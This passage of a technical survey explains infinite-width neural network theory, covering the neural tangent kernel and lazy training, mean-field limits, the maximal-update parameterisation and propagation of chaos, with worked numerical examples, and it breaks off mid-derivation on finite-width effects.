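### Why the kernel stays fixed while the output changes

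The way weight changes add up across neurons lets a network learn while the gradients that drive its learning stay the same.

Suppose the two inputs 60° apart have targets 3 and 1, and the network starts with output 0 at both. Over the whole of training, the output weight of neuron i changes by

(1/√n) × (3.25 φ(wᵢ·x₁) − 0.53 φ(wᵢ·x₂)),

where 3.25 and −0.53 are the coefficients that kernel regression with Θ would use. For a neuron whose weighted sum is 1 on both inputs, the change is 0.27 at width 100 and 0.027 at width 10,000, compared with a typical starting size of 1. The input weights change by similar amounts.

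The output still reaches its targets because these n small changes add up in the same direction, as in the earlier calculation for kernel scaling.

The kernel Θ changes by only about 1/n, because the effects of individual neurons mostly cancel. Θ is an average over neurons, so a change of order 1/√n in every neuron could alter it by at most that order. But to first order, a neuron's effect on Θ changes sign with its output weight vᵢ, which is positive as often as negative.

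Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, measured this in networks with three hidden layers of width n, trained for 131,072 steps on 128 MNIST digits. The kernel changed roughly in proportion to 1/n. Relative to their starting size, the first and last layers of weights changed roughly in proportion to 1/√n, and the matrices between hidden layers roughly in proportion to 1/n. The matrices between hidden layers changed less because a similar total movement was spread over n² entries instead of a number proportional to n.

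The kernel of a network of finite width n differs from the infinite-width kernel by about 1/√n because of its random initialization, which is much more than it later drifts during training. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues found that a network's own initial kernel predicted its training more accurately than the infinite-width kernel did. As width grows, the kernel can therefore become nearly constant during training well before it stops depending noticeably on the random initialization.

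### What a fixed kernel learns first

With Θ constant, the equation for the outputs at the training inputs contains only the residuals. In continuous time, the list of residuals r obeys

dr/dt = −η Θ r,

where Θ now stands for the D × D table of kernel values between training inputs. The way to solve it is to find the eigenvectors of this table, the patterns across the training examples that Θ only multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue λ. The part of the residuals that lies along an eigenvector shrinks as e^(−ηλt), independently of the other parts. Patterns with large eigenvalues are learned quickly, and patterns with small ones may take so long that training stops first.

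For two inputs, suppose Θ has 1 on the diagonal and 0.471 off it. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the labels split into a common part, which is the same at both inputs, and a difference part, which has opposite signs. The eigenvalues are 1 + 0.471 = 1.471 and 1 − 0.471 = 0.529, so the network learns the common part 1.471/0.529 ≈ 2.8 times faster than the difference part. Labels of 3 and 1 have a common part of 2 at both inputs and a difference part of +1 at the first and −1 at the second. Training from outputs of 0 runs as follows.

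| Training time ηt | Common part still to learn | Difference still to learn | Output at first input (target 3) | Output at second input (target 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 59% | 1.95 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 5% | 35% | 2.55 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 12% | 2.87 | 1.12 |
| 8 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 2.99 | 1.01 |

The output at the second input rises above its target of 1 and then falls back to it. The network first raises both outputs together, because the two inputs are fairly similar under the kernel, and separates them later. At a new input halfway between the two, the prediction depends only on the part common to both outputs. It is within 5% of its final value of 2.18 by time 2, when the network has learned only two-thirds of the difference between the outputs.

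Real data give a much wider range of eigenvalues. Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest for 512 MNIST digits and found 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The largest belongs to a nearly constant function, which the network learns about 42 times faster than the next pattern. They took this as an argument for early stopping, since the patterns learned most slowly are often the noisiest.

Jacot et al. also tested the prediction that a network's output moves in a straight line toward a target built from a single eigenvector of the kernel, without changing in other directions. They trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the wider ones kept closer to the line. The narrower ones learned faster, probably because their kernels grew during training, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

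At the end of training, the prediction at an input x is

kernel regression on the targets + [f₀(x) − kernel regression on the starting outputs],

where f₀ is the untrained network and both regressions use Θ. The first term is the same for every seed. The bracket is what remains of the random start. It is zero at the training inputs and averages to zero over seeds, because the untrained outputs do. An ensemble of infinitely many infinitely wide networks thus predicts exactly what kernel regression with the NTK predicts, and the ensemble and kernel views agree in this limit. A single infinitely wide network still depends on its seed. At the halfway input in the example, the standard deviation over seeds is 0.13, down from 0.71 before training.

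In 2019 Lee and colleagues compared this formula with an ensemble of 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons, trained on 128 examples. The mean and spread of the outputs followed the predicted curves throughout training. Lee and colleagues also pointed out that this spread generally differs from the uncertainty of a Gaussian process fitted to the data. The two are equal if only the output weights are trained, because Θ is then the covariance K. When all layers are trained, gradient descent still produces Gaussian outputs, but in general their distribution does not correspond to Bayesian inference under any model.

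### Wide networks as linear models

Lee and colleagues turned the kernel result into a statement about the parameters. They replaced the network with its linearisation,

f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + Σₚ ∂f₀(x)/∂θₚ × (change in θₚ),

and proved that training the network and training the linearisation give nearly the same outputs. With high probability over the random start, the gap at any input of length at most 1 stays below a constant times 1/√n for the whole of training, however long it lasts. Unlike Jacot and colleagues, they let all the widths grow together and allowed steps of finite size.

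The theorem covers squared error, gradient descent on the full training set and smooth activation functions. The smallest eigenvalue of Θ must be above zero, and the learning rate must be below

η_critical = 2/(λ_min + λ_max),

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. The condition on the smallest eigenvalue is mild. Jacot and colleagues had already proved that it holds for any distinct inputs of length 1 when the network has at least one hidden layer, bias terms and an activation function that is not a polynomial.

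Numerical checks from 2019 covered settings beyond those of the theorem. A ReLU network with five hidden layers of width 2,048, trained on 256 CIFAR-10 images to tell horses from planes, closely matched its linearisation in both its outputs and its individual weights. So did a convolutional network with 512 channels. In the most demanding check, a shallow wide residual network with 1,024 channels also stayed close to its linearisation when trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with small random batches and momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next).

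These checks support linearity in the settings Lee and colleagues tested, where they chose networks wide enough and learning rates small enough for the approximation to hold. The error fell as networks widened but rose with the number of training examples, which they varied from 32 to 4,096. The infinite-width theorem assumes a fixed training set as the width n grows, but in practice the width is often fixed while the amount of data grows. Lee and colleagues thought that some layers of modern networks might operate far from the linear regime.

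Related work used the same idea to explain why training succeeds. The loss of a neural network has many valleys and saddle points as a function of the weights, so it is not obvious why gradient descent doesn't get stuck. But squared error has a single minimum as a function of the outputs. Golikov and colleagues summarise the argument, which Simon Du and co-workers made rigorous. If the smallest eigenvalue of Θ starts at λ₀ and never falls below λ₀/2, the sum of the squared residuals shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t), with t measured in units of 1/η. The faster the residuals shrink, the less the weights move in total, and in a wide enough network this movement is too small to halve the eigenvalue.

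According to *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, several such proofs jointly imply that training error falls exponentially to zero, that the network's parameters stay close to those of the linearised model, and that the two trained models give similar outputs at a randomly chosen new input. The last result matters most for prediction because two models could agree on all the training data and still differ elsewhere.

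### The scale of the output, not the width

All of these results use kernel scaling. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that this scaling causes the kernel regime, and that width matters only because the scaling depends on it. Their argument applies to almost any model with adjustable parameters.

Suppose a model has one parameter w and output α(w + w²/2), where α is a fixed scale. It starts at w = 0 with output 0, and the target is 1, so training must bring w + w²/2 to 1/α. Up to a constant factor, the kernel of this model is (1 + w)², which grows from 1 to 1 + 2/α during training. The kernel triples when α = 1 but grows by only 2% when α = 100, so at the larger scale the model trains almost exactly like a linear one. This happens even though the model has no width, because a large scale lets a tiny change in w produce the whole required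 change in the output, and any smooth function is nearly linear over a tiny change.

Chizat and colleagues proved the general version. If the output is zero at the start, the gap between the model and its linearisation over a fixed training period shrinks as 1/α. They also gave a measure of how far a model is from this regime,

κ = (distance from starting output to target) × (curvature)/(slope)²,

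where slope and curvature refer to the output as a function of the parameters. When κ is much smaller than 1, the loss falls substantially before the gradients have time to change, and training is lazy. For a network with one hidden layer and output scale s, the average of κ is at most of order

1/√n + 1/(n s).

Kernel scaling, s = 1/√n, makes this 2/√n, which is 0.2 at width 100 and 0.02 at width 10,000. Mean-field scaling, s = 1/n, keeps it at about 1 at any width. A wide network therefore becomes a kernel method if n s goes to infinity with n, but not under mean-field scaling, the borderline case where n s stays at 1.

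Building the 1/√n into the size of the starting weights, as is common, makes the gradients with respect to the output weights larger by a factor of √n. Golikov and colleagues show that if the learning rate does not depend on the width, the output weights then change by more than their starting size and the kernel does not settle. Lee and colleagues recover linear behaviour in this setup by shrinking the learning rate in proportion to 1/n.

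Experiments by Chizat and colleagues suggest that the kernel regime is often undesirable. In one, a network with 50 ReLU neurons learned from 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions to imitate a network with three neurons. Increasing the starting weights, which has the same effect as a larger α, steadily raised the error on new inputs until it levelled off at the error of the linearised model.

The 2019 version of the paper repeats the experiment on CIFAR-10 with VGG-11, a standard convolutional network. As α rose from 1 to 10 million, accuracy dropped and then levelled off. Even with networks seven to eight times wider, the linearised VGG-11 reached only 61.7% test accuracy, against 89.7% with ordinary training. A linearised residual network reached 56.7%, against 91.0%.

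The linearised networks had low accuracy on the training images too, at 61.0% and 55.0%, although they had far more parameters than examples. Chizat and colleagues traced this to very uneven eigenvalues. In principle the linear model can fit all the training images, but the patterns it learns slowly would take far longer than any practical training run. So part of the gap comes from optimisation, and solving the kernel equations exactly can do better than gradient descent. The section "Whether a fixed kernel can match a trained network" covers those comparisons.

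Chizat and colleagues accepted the theorems showing that standard networks become lazy if all their layers grow without limit. But they concluded that the networks that perform well are far from that limit.

### What takes a network out of the kernel regime

Even with kernel scaling and a large width, ordinary training choices can violate the conditions of the theorems.

The linear approximation can fail at large learning rates. In the linear model, a step of size η multiplies the part of the residuals along an eigenvector of Θ with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. For the two inputs 60° apart, η_critical is 2/(0.529 + 1.471) = 1. At η = 1.5, the factor for the part common to both inputs is 1 − 1.5 × 1.471 ≈ −1.21, so that part of the error changes sign and grows by 21% at every step. The linear model diverges, but the network does not necessarily diverge. As the residuals grow, the network's weights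 move further, Θ changes, and the linear model no longer describes the network.

The limit on η tightens as the training set grows. With 1,000 inputs that are all 60° apart, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + 999 × 0.471 ≈ 472, and η_critical falls to about 0.004 for a loss summed over examples. The largest eigenvalue sets how fast the network learns the common part of the labels, and the smallest sets how fast it learns their finer differences. Because the largest eigenvalue limits η, the network learns the finer differences slowly. Raising η to learn them faster may take training outside the region that the theorem covers.

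Weight decay is a more direct violation, because it moves the weights even when fitting the data doesn't require it. If each step also shrinks every weight by 0.1%, the weights halve after 693 steps, ignoring the gradient from the data. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Θ is quadratic in the weights, so it falls to a quarter of its starting value. This calculation doesn't depend on the width n, so a wider network stays in the kernel regime no longer than a narrow one once the decay has had time to act.

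In the 2026 condensation experiment by Xu, Lin and colleagues, weight decay had this effect long after the network had fitted its data. The theory still holds if training penalises the distance from the starting weights instead of the distance from zero. The linear model then becomes kernel ridge regression, which is kernel regression with a term that discourages large coefficients. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* uses this form.

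A third violation comes from cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, the loss is log(1 + e^(−yf)), which approaches zero only as the output f goes to infinity with the same sign as y. The error signal therefore never vanishes, and the outputs keep growing, though only logarithmically. With one training example and a fixed kernel, the output is about 6.9 when ηΘt is 1,000 and 13.8 when it is a million. A very wide network can therefore train for a long time before its weights have moved far, but for any finite width, no bound on their movement holds for unlimited training. The second theorem of Jacot and colleagues covers cross-entropy only because it fixes the training time before letting the width grow.

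In 2019, Lee and colleagues found that a wide network stayed close to its linearisation when trained on the full MNIST training set with cross-entropy loss and momentum. With narrower networks on a CIFAR task, the outputs of the network and its linearisation diverged early, and the gap grew much larger late in training. Widening the networks delayed the divergence.

St-Arnaud and colleagues found in 2025 that, in the lazy regime, the change in each neuron's activation vanishes as the width grows, but the length of the vector of these changes does not. They also proved that the activations of the last hidden layer do not stay constant, and argued that the division between lazy training and feature learning is too simple. These results are compatible with the older theorems. If n neurons each change by about 1/√n, the vector of changes has a length of order 1. For ReLU and inputs of length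 1, the activation vector has length √(n/2), which is about 71 at width 10,000, so a change of length 1 is about 1.4% of it. Whether to call such a change feature learning is partly a matter of definition, since it is large enough to alter the output but too small to alter the kernel.

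## The case that neurons become independent and still learn features: the mean-field limit

When the output is divided by n instead of √n, the hidden layer learns, because the amount each neuron changes does not shrink as the network widens. The name "mean field" comes from physics, where it describes particles that affect one another only through a field to which each contributes about equally. E, Ma and colleagues (2020) explain in *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* that in a network with one hidden layer, the neurons are the particles and the network's function is the field.

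A network small enough to solve by hand shows the contrast with kernel scaling. Its input is a single number z, and its only training example is z = 1 with target 1. Every weight starts at 1 or −1, which gives four types of neuron, and each type makes up a quarter of the network. Neurons with w = −1 output 0 at z = 1 and never change. In the others, v changes in proportion to w and w in proportion to v, so training multiplies v + w by some factor g and divides v − w by the same factor. Neurons that start with v = w = 1 grow to v = w = g. Those that start with v = −1 and w = 1 shrink to −1/g and 1/g. The output is

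f(1) = (s n/4)(g² − 1/g²),

and training stops when it reaches 1.

| Scaling | Width | Growing weights, from 1 to | Shrinking weights, from 1 to | Growth of the NTK at z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 100 | 1.10 | 0.91 | 2% |
| Kernel | 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.02% |
| Mean-field | 100 | 2.06 | 0.49 | 124% |
| Mean-field | 10,000 | 2.06 | 0.49 | 124% |

The near-linearity bound from "The case that a wide network averages many nearly independent parts" no longer helps here. Under kernel scaling, the bound shrinks as n grows because R², the squared distance that all the weights together move, stays bounded. Under mean-field scaling, the bound is βR²/(2n), with n in place of √n, but R² is 0.69n because half of the neurons move by an amount of order one. With β = 1, as in this example, the bound therefore stays at 0.35 however wide the network is. The true nonlinear part is 0.21 out of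 a total change of 1, so a linear approximation misses about a fifth of the change.

### An equation for the population

A neuron with weights θ = (v, w) has output σ(x; θ) = v φ(w·x). Under mean-field scaling, the network's output f(x) is the average of σ(x; θᵢ) over the neurons, so it depends only on the distribution ρ of their weights, not on which neuron has which weights.

The learning rate is proportional to n, which cancels the 1/n in the gradient. With time measured in units of 1/η, neuron i then moves according to

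dθᵢ/dt = −∇Ψ(θᵢ; ρ), where Ψ(θ; ρ) = Σⱼ rⱼ σ(xⱼ; θ).

Every neuron slides downhill on the same landscape Ψ. Since rⱼ is f(xⱼ) − yⱼ, the landscape has two parts:

Ψ(θ; ρ) = −Σⱼ yⱼ σ(xⱼ; θ) + E[Σⱼ σ(xⱼ; θ) σ(xⱼ; θ′)], with θ′ drawn from ρ.

The part with the targets attracts neurons to weights whose outputs agree with the targets. The other part repels them from weights whose outputs resemble what the population already produces. Neurons affect one another only through this repulsion.

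To get an equation for ρ, suppose that each neuron has a single weight. Neurons move continuously, and none appear or vanish, so the share of neurons between two points a and b changes only when neurons cross a or b. The flow past a point is the density there times the velocity, −∇Ψ. Inflow minus outflow over a very short interval, in any number of dimensions, gives

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ ∇Ψ(θ; ρ)).

This is the mean-field equation. It also holds exactly for a finite network if ρ consists of n point masses, one per neuron. Infinite width matters because the initial distribution then doesn't depend on the random seed, so its evolution doesn't either.

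Mathematicians call the solution a Wasserstein gradient flow. An ordinary gradient step with learning rate ηn is, to first order, the choice of new weights that minimises

loss + (1/2η) × (average squared distance that the neurons move).

The labels on neurons are irrelevant, so the natural distance between two populations pairs their neurons to make the average squared movement as small as possible. If two neurons start with weights 0 and 2 and end at 2 and 1, respectively, tracking each one gives an average squared movement of 2.5. Pairing 0 with 1 and 2 with 2 reduces the average to 0.5. The square root of this smallest average is the Wasserstein distance, and the mean-field equation is steepest descent on the loss when this distance measures the size of a step.

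The loss is convex in ρ, although not in the weights. If two populations each have a loss of at most 0.1, a population made up of half of each does too. Convexity alone does not guarantee that gradient descent will minimize the loss. Gradient descent moves neurons continuously and cannot make them jump, so a population may be unable to reach a better one by moving downhill.

### What the convergence theorems cover

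Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that the trained network follows this equation. They start the neurons as independent draws from ρ₀ and train with small steps of size ε, using a fresh example at every step, so that the loss is the error on the whole data distribution and not on a fixed training set. If each neuron has p weights, then after training for a time t the distribution of the neurons, and the loss, differ from the prediction by at most about

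C e^(Ct) × √(p + log(n/ε)) × (the larger of 1/√n and √ε),

with high probability, where the constant C does not depend on n. With p = 100, n = 10,000 and ε = 1/n, everything after C e^(Ct) comes to 0.11. The exponential factor is the weak point, because the guarantee becomes worthless if training takes long. Mei and colleagues did not expect to improve it without further assumptions, since the theorem also has to cover unstable training.

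The assumptions are also restrictive. Neuron outputs and labels must be bounded, and the gradients of both parts of Ψ must be bounded and change smoothly. The running example violates the bound on outputs, because v φ(w·x) has no upper limit when v is trainable. The equation still tracked such a network well in simulation in 2018, with 800 ReLU neurons and 320-dimensional inputs from two Gaussian classes. It reproduced the long flat stretches in the loss and the sudden drops that followed.

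A network can follow the equation and still reach a poor solution. In another simulation from 2018, Mei and colleagues used an activation function that first falls and then rises, and trained two networks that differed only in the size of their starting weights. One ended with a low error and the other with a high error, and the equation predicted both outcomes.

Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, found conditions that rule out such failures. The loss must be convex in the network's output. The neurons must be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying a neuron's weights by a positive factor multiplies its output by a fixed power of that factor. A ReLU neuron is homogeneous, since doubling both v and w multiplies v φ(w·x) by four. The initial neurons must also be spread over all directions of weight space. Under these conditions,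 if the mean-field flow converges, it converges to the lowest loss possible for any population of neurons.

The toy network shows why the spread matters. If we remove the neurons that start at v = w = 1, the only active ones have v = −1 and w = 1. Their contribution is negative and shrinks towards 0, so the output never rises above 0 and the loss never falls below 1/2. If instead just 1% of the neurons start at v = w = 1, they grow until 0.01 × g² is about 1, when g is about 10, and the network fits its example. Homogeneity makes this possible, because a neuron pointing in a useful direction grows at a rate proportional to its size as long as an error remains.

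The theorem assumes convergence instead of proving it, and it gives no rate in time or width. Convergence can be very slow. E and colleagues report that for some smooth targets with d-dimensional inputs, the error of the mean-field flow cannot fall faster than roughly t^(−4/(d−2)). For d = 22 that is t^(−0.2), and at that rate, halving the error takes 32 times as much training time.

### Independent given the shared field

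The starting weights are independent, but training couples them through f. As n grows, the weights of any fixed number of neurons at time t still behave more and more like independent draws from ρₜ. Probability theorists call this propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means the initial independence.

At finite width, the coupling between neurons is visible. Suppose that in the toy network of width 100, a seed produces 30 growing neurons instead of 25, and correspondingly fewer inactive ones. The network reaches its target sooner, and all 30 stop at 1.89 instead of 2.06. At width 10,000, the typical relative imbalance is ten times smaller, for example 2,550 growing neurons instead of 2,500, and they stop at 2.04. The growing neurons all deviate by the same amount because they share the same residual history, and the deviation fades as that history becomes the same for every seed.

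The neurons are therefore independent only given the field. If the target were 2 instead of 1, every growing neuron would end at 2.85. Each neuron responds to the residual of the whole population, so the neurons can divide a task without depending on any other neuron in particular. In the ensemble view, by contrast, each member has its own residual, and all members would learn the same thing.

Small dependences can also add up, as they did between groups of neurons under kernel scaling. A calculation with noisy training shows by how much. Mei and colleagues analysed gradient descent with weight decay and a little Gaussian noise added at each step. The population then settles into a unique distribution,

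ρ(θ) proportional to exp(−[Ψ(θ; ρ) + weight-decay penalty]/ν),

where ν is the strength of the noise. This equation is self-consistent, since ρ appears on both sides. The time it takes to settle does not depend on the width, though it can grow exponentially with the number of weights per neuron.

In the simplest network, each neuron has one weight θ and outputs θ. Let the target be 1, the penalty 0.125 θ² and ν 0.25. If the average weight is m, the equation makes each neuron Gaussian with variance 1 and mean 4(1 − m). This mean must equal m, so m = 0.8. In the infinite-width limit, the neurons are therefore independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0.8 and variance 1.

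For finite n the joint distribution is also Gaussian, and two neurons have a correlation of about −0.8/n, which is only −0.008 at width 100. If the neurons were independent, the variance of the output at that width would be 0.01, but the repulsion between neurons reduces it by four-fifths, to exactly 0.002.

*Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) studies networks drawn from a probability distribution that favours low training loss, instead of networks trained by gradient descent. The infinite-width limit of such a distribution is generally a mixture of several solutions, and neurons are independent only within each solution, which is a weaker form of propagation of chaos. Suppose a weight averages 1 across neurons in half of all networks and −1 in the other half. The weights of two neurons in the same network then have a covariance of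 1 at any width. Widening the network does not remove the resulting variance between networks, but averaging several networks would reduce it.

### Merging networks trained in parallel

If neurons in separately trained networks are all nearly independent draws from the same ρ, we can pool them. In *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, Nitanda, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer trained with noise and weight decay. They train M networks of n neurons in parallel and merge them into a single network with Mn neurons, which computes the average of the M outputs.

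Suppose that no neuron's output exceeds 1 in size. After long training with small steps, the expected squared gap between one network and the infinitely wide one, at any given input, is at most

4/n + 8√(B/(νn)),

where B is a constant that depends on the loss. For the merged network the limit is

4/(Mn) + (8/M)√(B/(νn)) + 2B/(νn).

The last term, which bounds the finite-width bias, does not contain M.

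With B = 0.5, ν = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.57 for one network, 0.067 for ten merged networks and 0.016 for a hundred. Merging more networks cannot bring it below 0.01, but making each network ten times as wide lowers that limit to 0.001. A single network with 100,000 neurons has a bound of 0.18, which is higher than the 0.067 for ten networks of 10,000. These are upper bounds, and the one for a single network relies on a crude estimate of the correlation between its neurons, so they don't show that ten small networks outperform one large one.

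The improvement over earlier work is in B. Earlier bounds multiplied 1/n by a factor that could grow exponentially as the noise weakened, and Nitanda and colleagues removed that factor from the width term. Weak noise still slows training exponentially, so the theorem is of little use for ordinary training, which adds no noise of this kind. In their tests on two small artificial tasks, the largest gap between the merged network and a very wide one shrank as either M or n grew.

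They also tried the idea on language models, where the theory doesn't apply. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves a model's weights fixed and adds to a weight matrix the product of two thin matrices. This product is a sum of terms that resemble neurons without an activation function. Nitanda and colleagues trained eight LoRA modules with 32 terms each and merged them by averaging. On eight tests of commonsense reasoning, the average accuracy of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters rose from 78.7% for the best single module to 82.7% for the merged module. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, it rose from 85.3% to 87.3%. The comparison doesn't include a single module with 256 terms, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from averaging over seeds and how much from size.

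### More than one hidden layer

The mean-field scale is harder to extend to deep networks, because dividing every layer's sums by n makes random signals shrink at each layer. As in the untrained network with one hidden layer, each random sum shrinks to about 1/√n, or 0.01 at width 10,000. After one more such layer, a ReLU network's signal is down to 0.0001. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) shows that under this scaling the inputs to every layer beyond the first vanish at the start of training, but that all layers can learn features after the first gradient step.

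In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) looked for the best scaling by giving each layer its own powers of n for the size of its starting weights and its learning rate, and asking which choices have a sensible limit. They proposed the maximal-update parameterisation (μP). The table compares the size of the weights as they act on the signal under μP and kernel scaling, leaving out constants.

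| Weights | Starting size, kernel | Learning rate, kernel | Starting size, μP | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | 1 | 1 | 1 | n |
| Between hidden layers | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/√n | 1 |
| Last hidden layer to output | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n |

With one hidden layer, the middle row disappears and μP is the same as mean-field scaling. With more hidden layers, the entries of the matrices between them start at about 0.01 at width 10,000, with random signs. A neuron adds up 10,000 of these entries, and because their signs are random, the sum has a size of about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1.

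Since the output weights have size 1/n, the gradient for each entry is about 0.0001. With a learning rate of order one, training changes each entry by about that much, or 1% of its starting size. But the changes line up with the signal from the layer below, so over 10,000 entries they add up to 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1, as large as the random part. Under kernel scaling, each entry changes by about 0.000001 and the sum by 0.01, which goes to zero as the width grows.

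The scaling is "maximal" because any larger updates would make the signals or their changes grow without bound as n increases. Yang and Hu showed that with the standard settings in common software, the learning rate must shrink as 1/n to keep training stable. The updates are then too small to learn features, and the limit is a kernel method.

They also proved that when a fully connected network trains for a number of steps that doesn't grow with width, every stable scaling of this type that lets the network train at all has one of two limits. Either the last hidden layer's representation changes, or the network follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. In every limit with feature learning, the untrained network outputs exactly 0. The split between the two cases applies only in the limit, so a finite-width network can still lie between them.

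In 2020, Yang and Hu computed the feature-learning limits for Word2Vec, a method that learns numerical representations of words, and for a task of recognising handwritten characters from a few examples. These limits outperformed both the kernel limits and finite-width networks, and the finite networks approached them as width increased. μP has since been useful for transferring training settings from narrow networks to wide ones, a use covered in "How close networks of practical size are to their infinite-width limits".

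Independence carries over to deep networks in a similar form. At large width, the activations of the neurons in a layer behave like independent draws from one distribution at any point in training. The shared field now consists of one kernel per layer,

Kₗ(x, x′) = E[φ(ζ(x)) φ(ζ(x′))],

where ζ(x) is the weighted sum that a neuron in layer l receives for input x. In the Bayesian version that Vaintrob and Hänni use, an untrained neuron in layer l + 1 has Gaussian sums with covariance Kₗ, leaving out bias terms. The data then reweight these neurons by a factor e^(−g), which makes neurons that help to lower the loss more common. The reweighted neurons determine the kernel Kₗ₊₁, and the kernels in turn determine g. A solution is a set of kernels that reproduces itself, just as the average of 0.8 did in the one-weight example.

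Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan derived the corresponding equations for gradient descent in 2022. One set of kernels compares activations at two inputs and two training times, and a second set does the same for gradients. Each neuron follows a random path governed by these kernels, and the kernels are averages over such paths. The equations don't depend on the width n, but they take a lot of computation to solve. With 100 training examples and 100 time steps, each kernel is a table of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers.

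### What infinite width can learn

Under kernel scaling, infinite width takes away some abilities that practical networks have. In 2020, E and colleagues trained networks of many widths to imitate a single neuron with 20 inputs. With mean-field scaling, which puts a factor of 1/n in front of the sum over neurons, the test error hardly changed with width. Without that factor, it changed abruptly once the network was wide enough to behave like a kernel method.

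Vaintrob and Hänni proved a general result of this kind in 2026. The inputs are lists of d bits, each 1 or −1, so there are 2^d possible inputs, and the target assigns each a number between −1 and 1. A target counts as learnable if the number of random examples needed for a small average error grows at most polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of d. For d = 50, the polynomial d³ is 125,000, while 2^d is about 10¹⁵. For a fixed depth, a target is learnable at infinite width if and only if it is learnable at some polynomial width. This happens exactly when some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target with small error.

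Kernel methods fail this test because they need more than polynomially many examples to learn some parities (products of a subset of the bits), even though small networks can compute them.

The Bayesian learner draws a network at random, with probability proportional to its probability before training times exp(−nb × training loss), where b is a constant. In the limit, an untrained random network computes the target to the required accuracy with probability about e^(−ns), where s measures the target's complexity independently of width. At n = 1,000 and s = 0.05, this probability is around 10⁻²². But the effect of the data also grows exponentially with n. If b = 1 and the accurate networks have a loss 0.1 lower than the others, the loss term multiplies their relative probability by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, which more than offsets their low initial probability.

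To show that a target computed by a small network has a small s, Vaintrob and Hänni clone the small network into a wide one. Suppose that it has two neurons per hidden layer and that the weights between two of its layers are

W = (1, 2) in row 1 and (3, −1) in row 2.

The neurons in the lower layer output z = (0.8, 0.4). Under μP scaling, the next layer receives Wz/√2, whose entries are 1.6/√2 = 1.13 and 2.0/√2 = 1.41.

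Now make two copies of every neuron. The wide matrix replaces each entry of W with a 2×2 block of the same number, divided by the square root of the number of copies:

rows 1 and 2: (1, 1, 2, 2)/√2

rows 3 and 4: (3, 3, −1, −1)/√2

The lower layer now outputs (0.8, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4). Row 1 gives 3.2/√2 = 2.26, and dividing by √4 for the new width gives 1.13 again. Row 3 gives 4.0/√2 = 2.83, which becomes 1.41 after the same division. Each copy has the same value as its original neuron, so the same argument applies to the next layer. The output is an average over neurons, so it doesn't change either. With m copies, the factor 1/√2 becomes 1/√m, and the function is the same for every m.

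An approximate clone has nonzero probability among random networks, although an exact one has probability zero. A neuron in a network of width 1,000 has 1,000 incoming weights from the hidden layer below. Only two combinations of these weights have to be close to their targets, one for each group of clones. The other 998 combinations can stay random, because they cancel whenever the neurons within a group agree. How unlikely it is for a neuron to meet these conditions therefore depends on the size of the small network and not on the width, as a bounded s requires.

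The reverse direction starts from the infinitely wide network and keeps a random selection of its neurons. Sampling alone is not enough, because the weights between layers must be rebuilt. Vaintrob and Hänni do this by splitting each layer's kernel into patterns with large and small eigenvalues. The eigenvalues sum to at most 1, so at most 100 of them can exceed 0.01, however wide the network is. The selected neurons reproduce the strong patterns, which carry what the network learned from the data. Fresh random noise replaces the weak ones, and the proof shows that this barely changes the output. The small network then agrees closely with the infinite one on all 2^d inputs at once.

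The bounds get much worse with depth. The width of the small network is polynomial in d, s and the inverse of the accuracy margin, but the exponent grows in proportion to the depth L. If each layer multiplied the required width by 1,000, three layers would need a width of 10⁹ and ten layers 10³⁰. Vaintrob and Hänni treat the depth as fixed and do not claim practical constants. They also do not claim that gradient descent finds the networks their Bayesian learner draws. The theorem strongly supports taking the mean-field limit seriously for shallow networks, since it shows that infinite width neither adds nor removes learnable targets. But the guarantee is too loose to connect the limit with any deep network that someone could train.

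## The case that finite width matters: interactions between neurons and the role of depth

In the theorems about the kernel and mean-field limits, the width n grows while the depth L stays fixed. A group of mathematicians and physicists objects that real networks are deep as well as wide. They argue that neurons in the same layer depend on each other even before training, and that this dependence builds up from layer to layer, so the ratio r = L/n matters, not just the width n.

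In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, based on research with the mathematician Boris Hanin, Roberts and Yaida (2021) sort networks by r, the ratio of depth to width n. If r is close to zero, the infinite-width limit describes the network decently, but in their view such a network is not really deep. If r is small but not negligible, neurons interact, which is the physicists' term for being statistically dependent, and corrections of order 1/n to the infinite-width limit account for these interactions. If r is large, the signals vary so much between random initializations that the network is useless.

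### Why neurons in one layer depend on each other

Take a fully connected ReLU network with L hidden layers of width n, standard Gaussian weights and no bias terms. ReLU removes half of the average squared signal, so common initialisation schemes compensate with a factor of 2. Neuron i of a layer then receives

zᵢ = √(2/n) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ(z′ⱼ),

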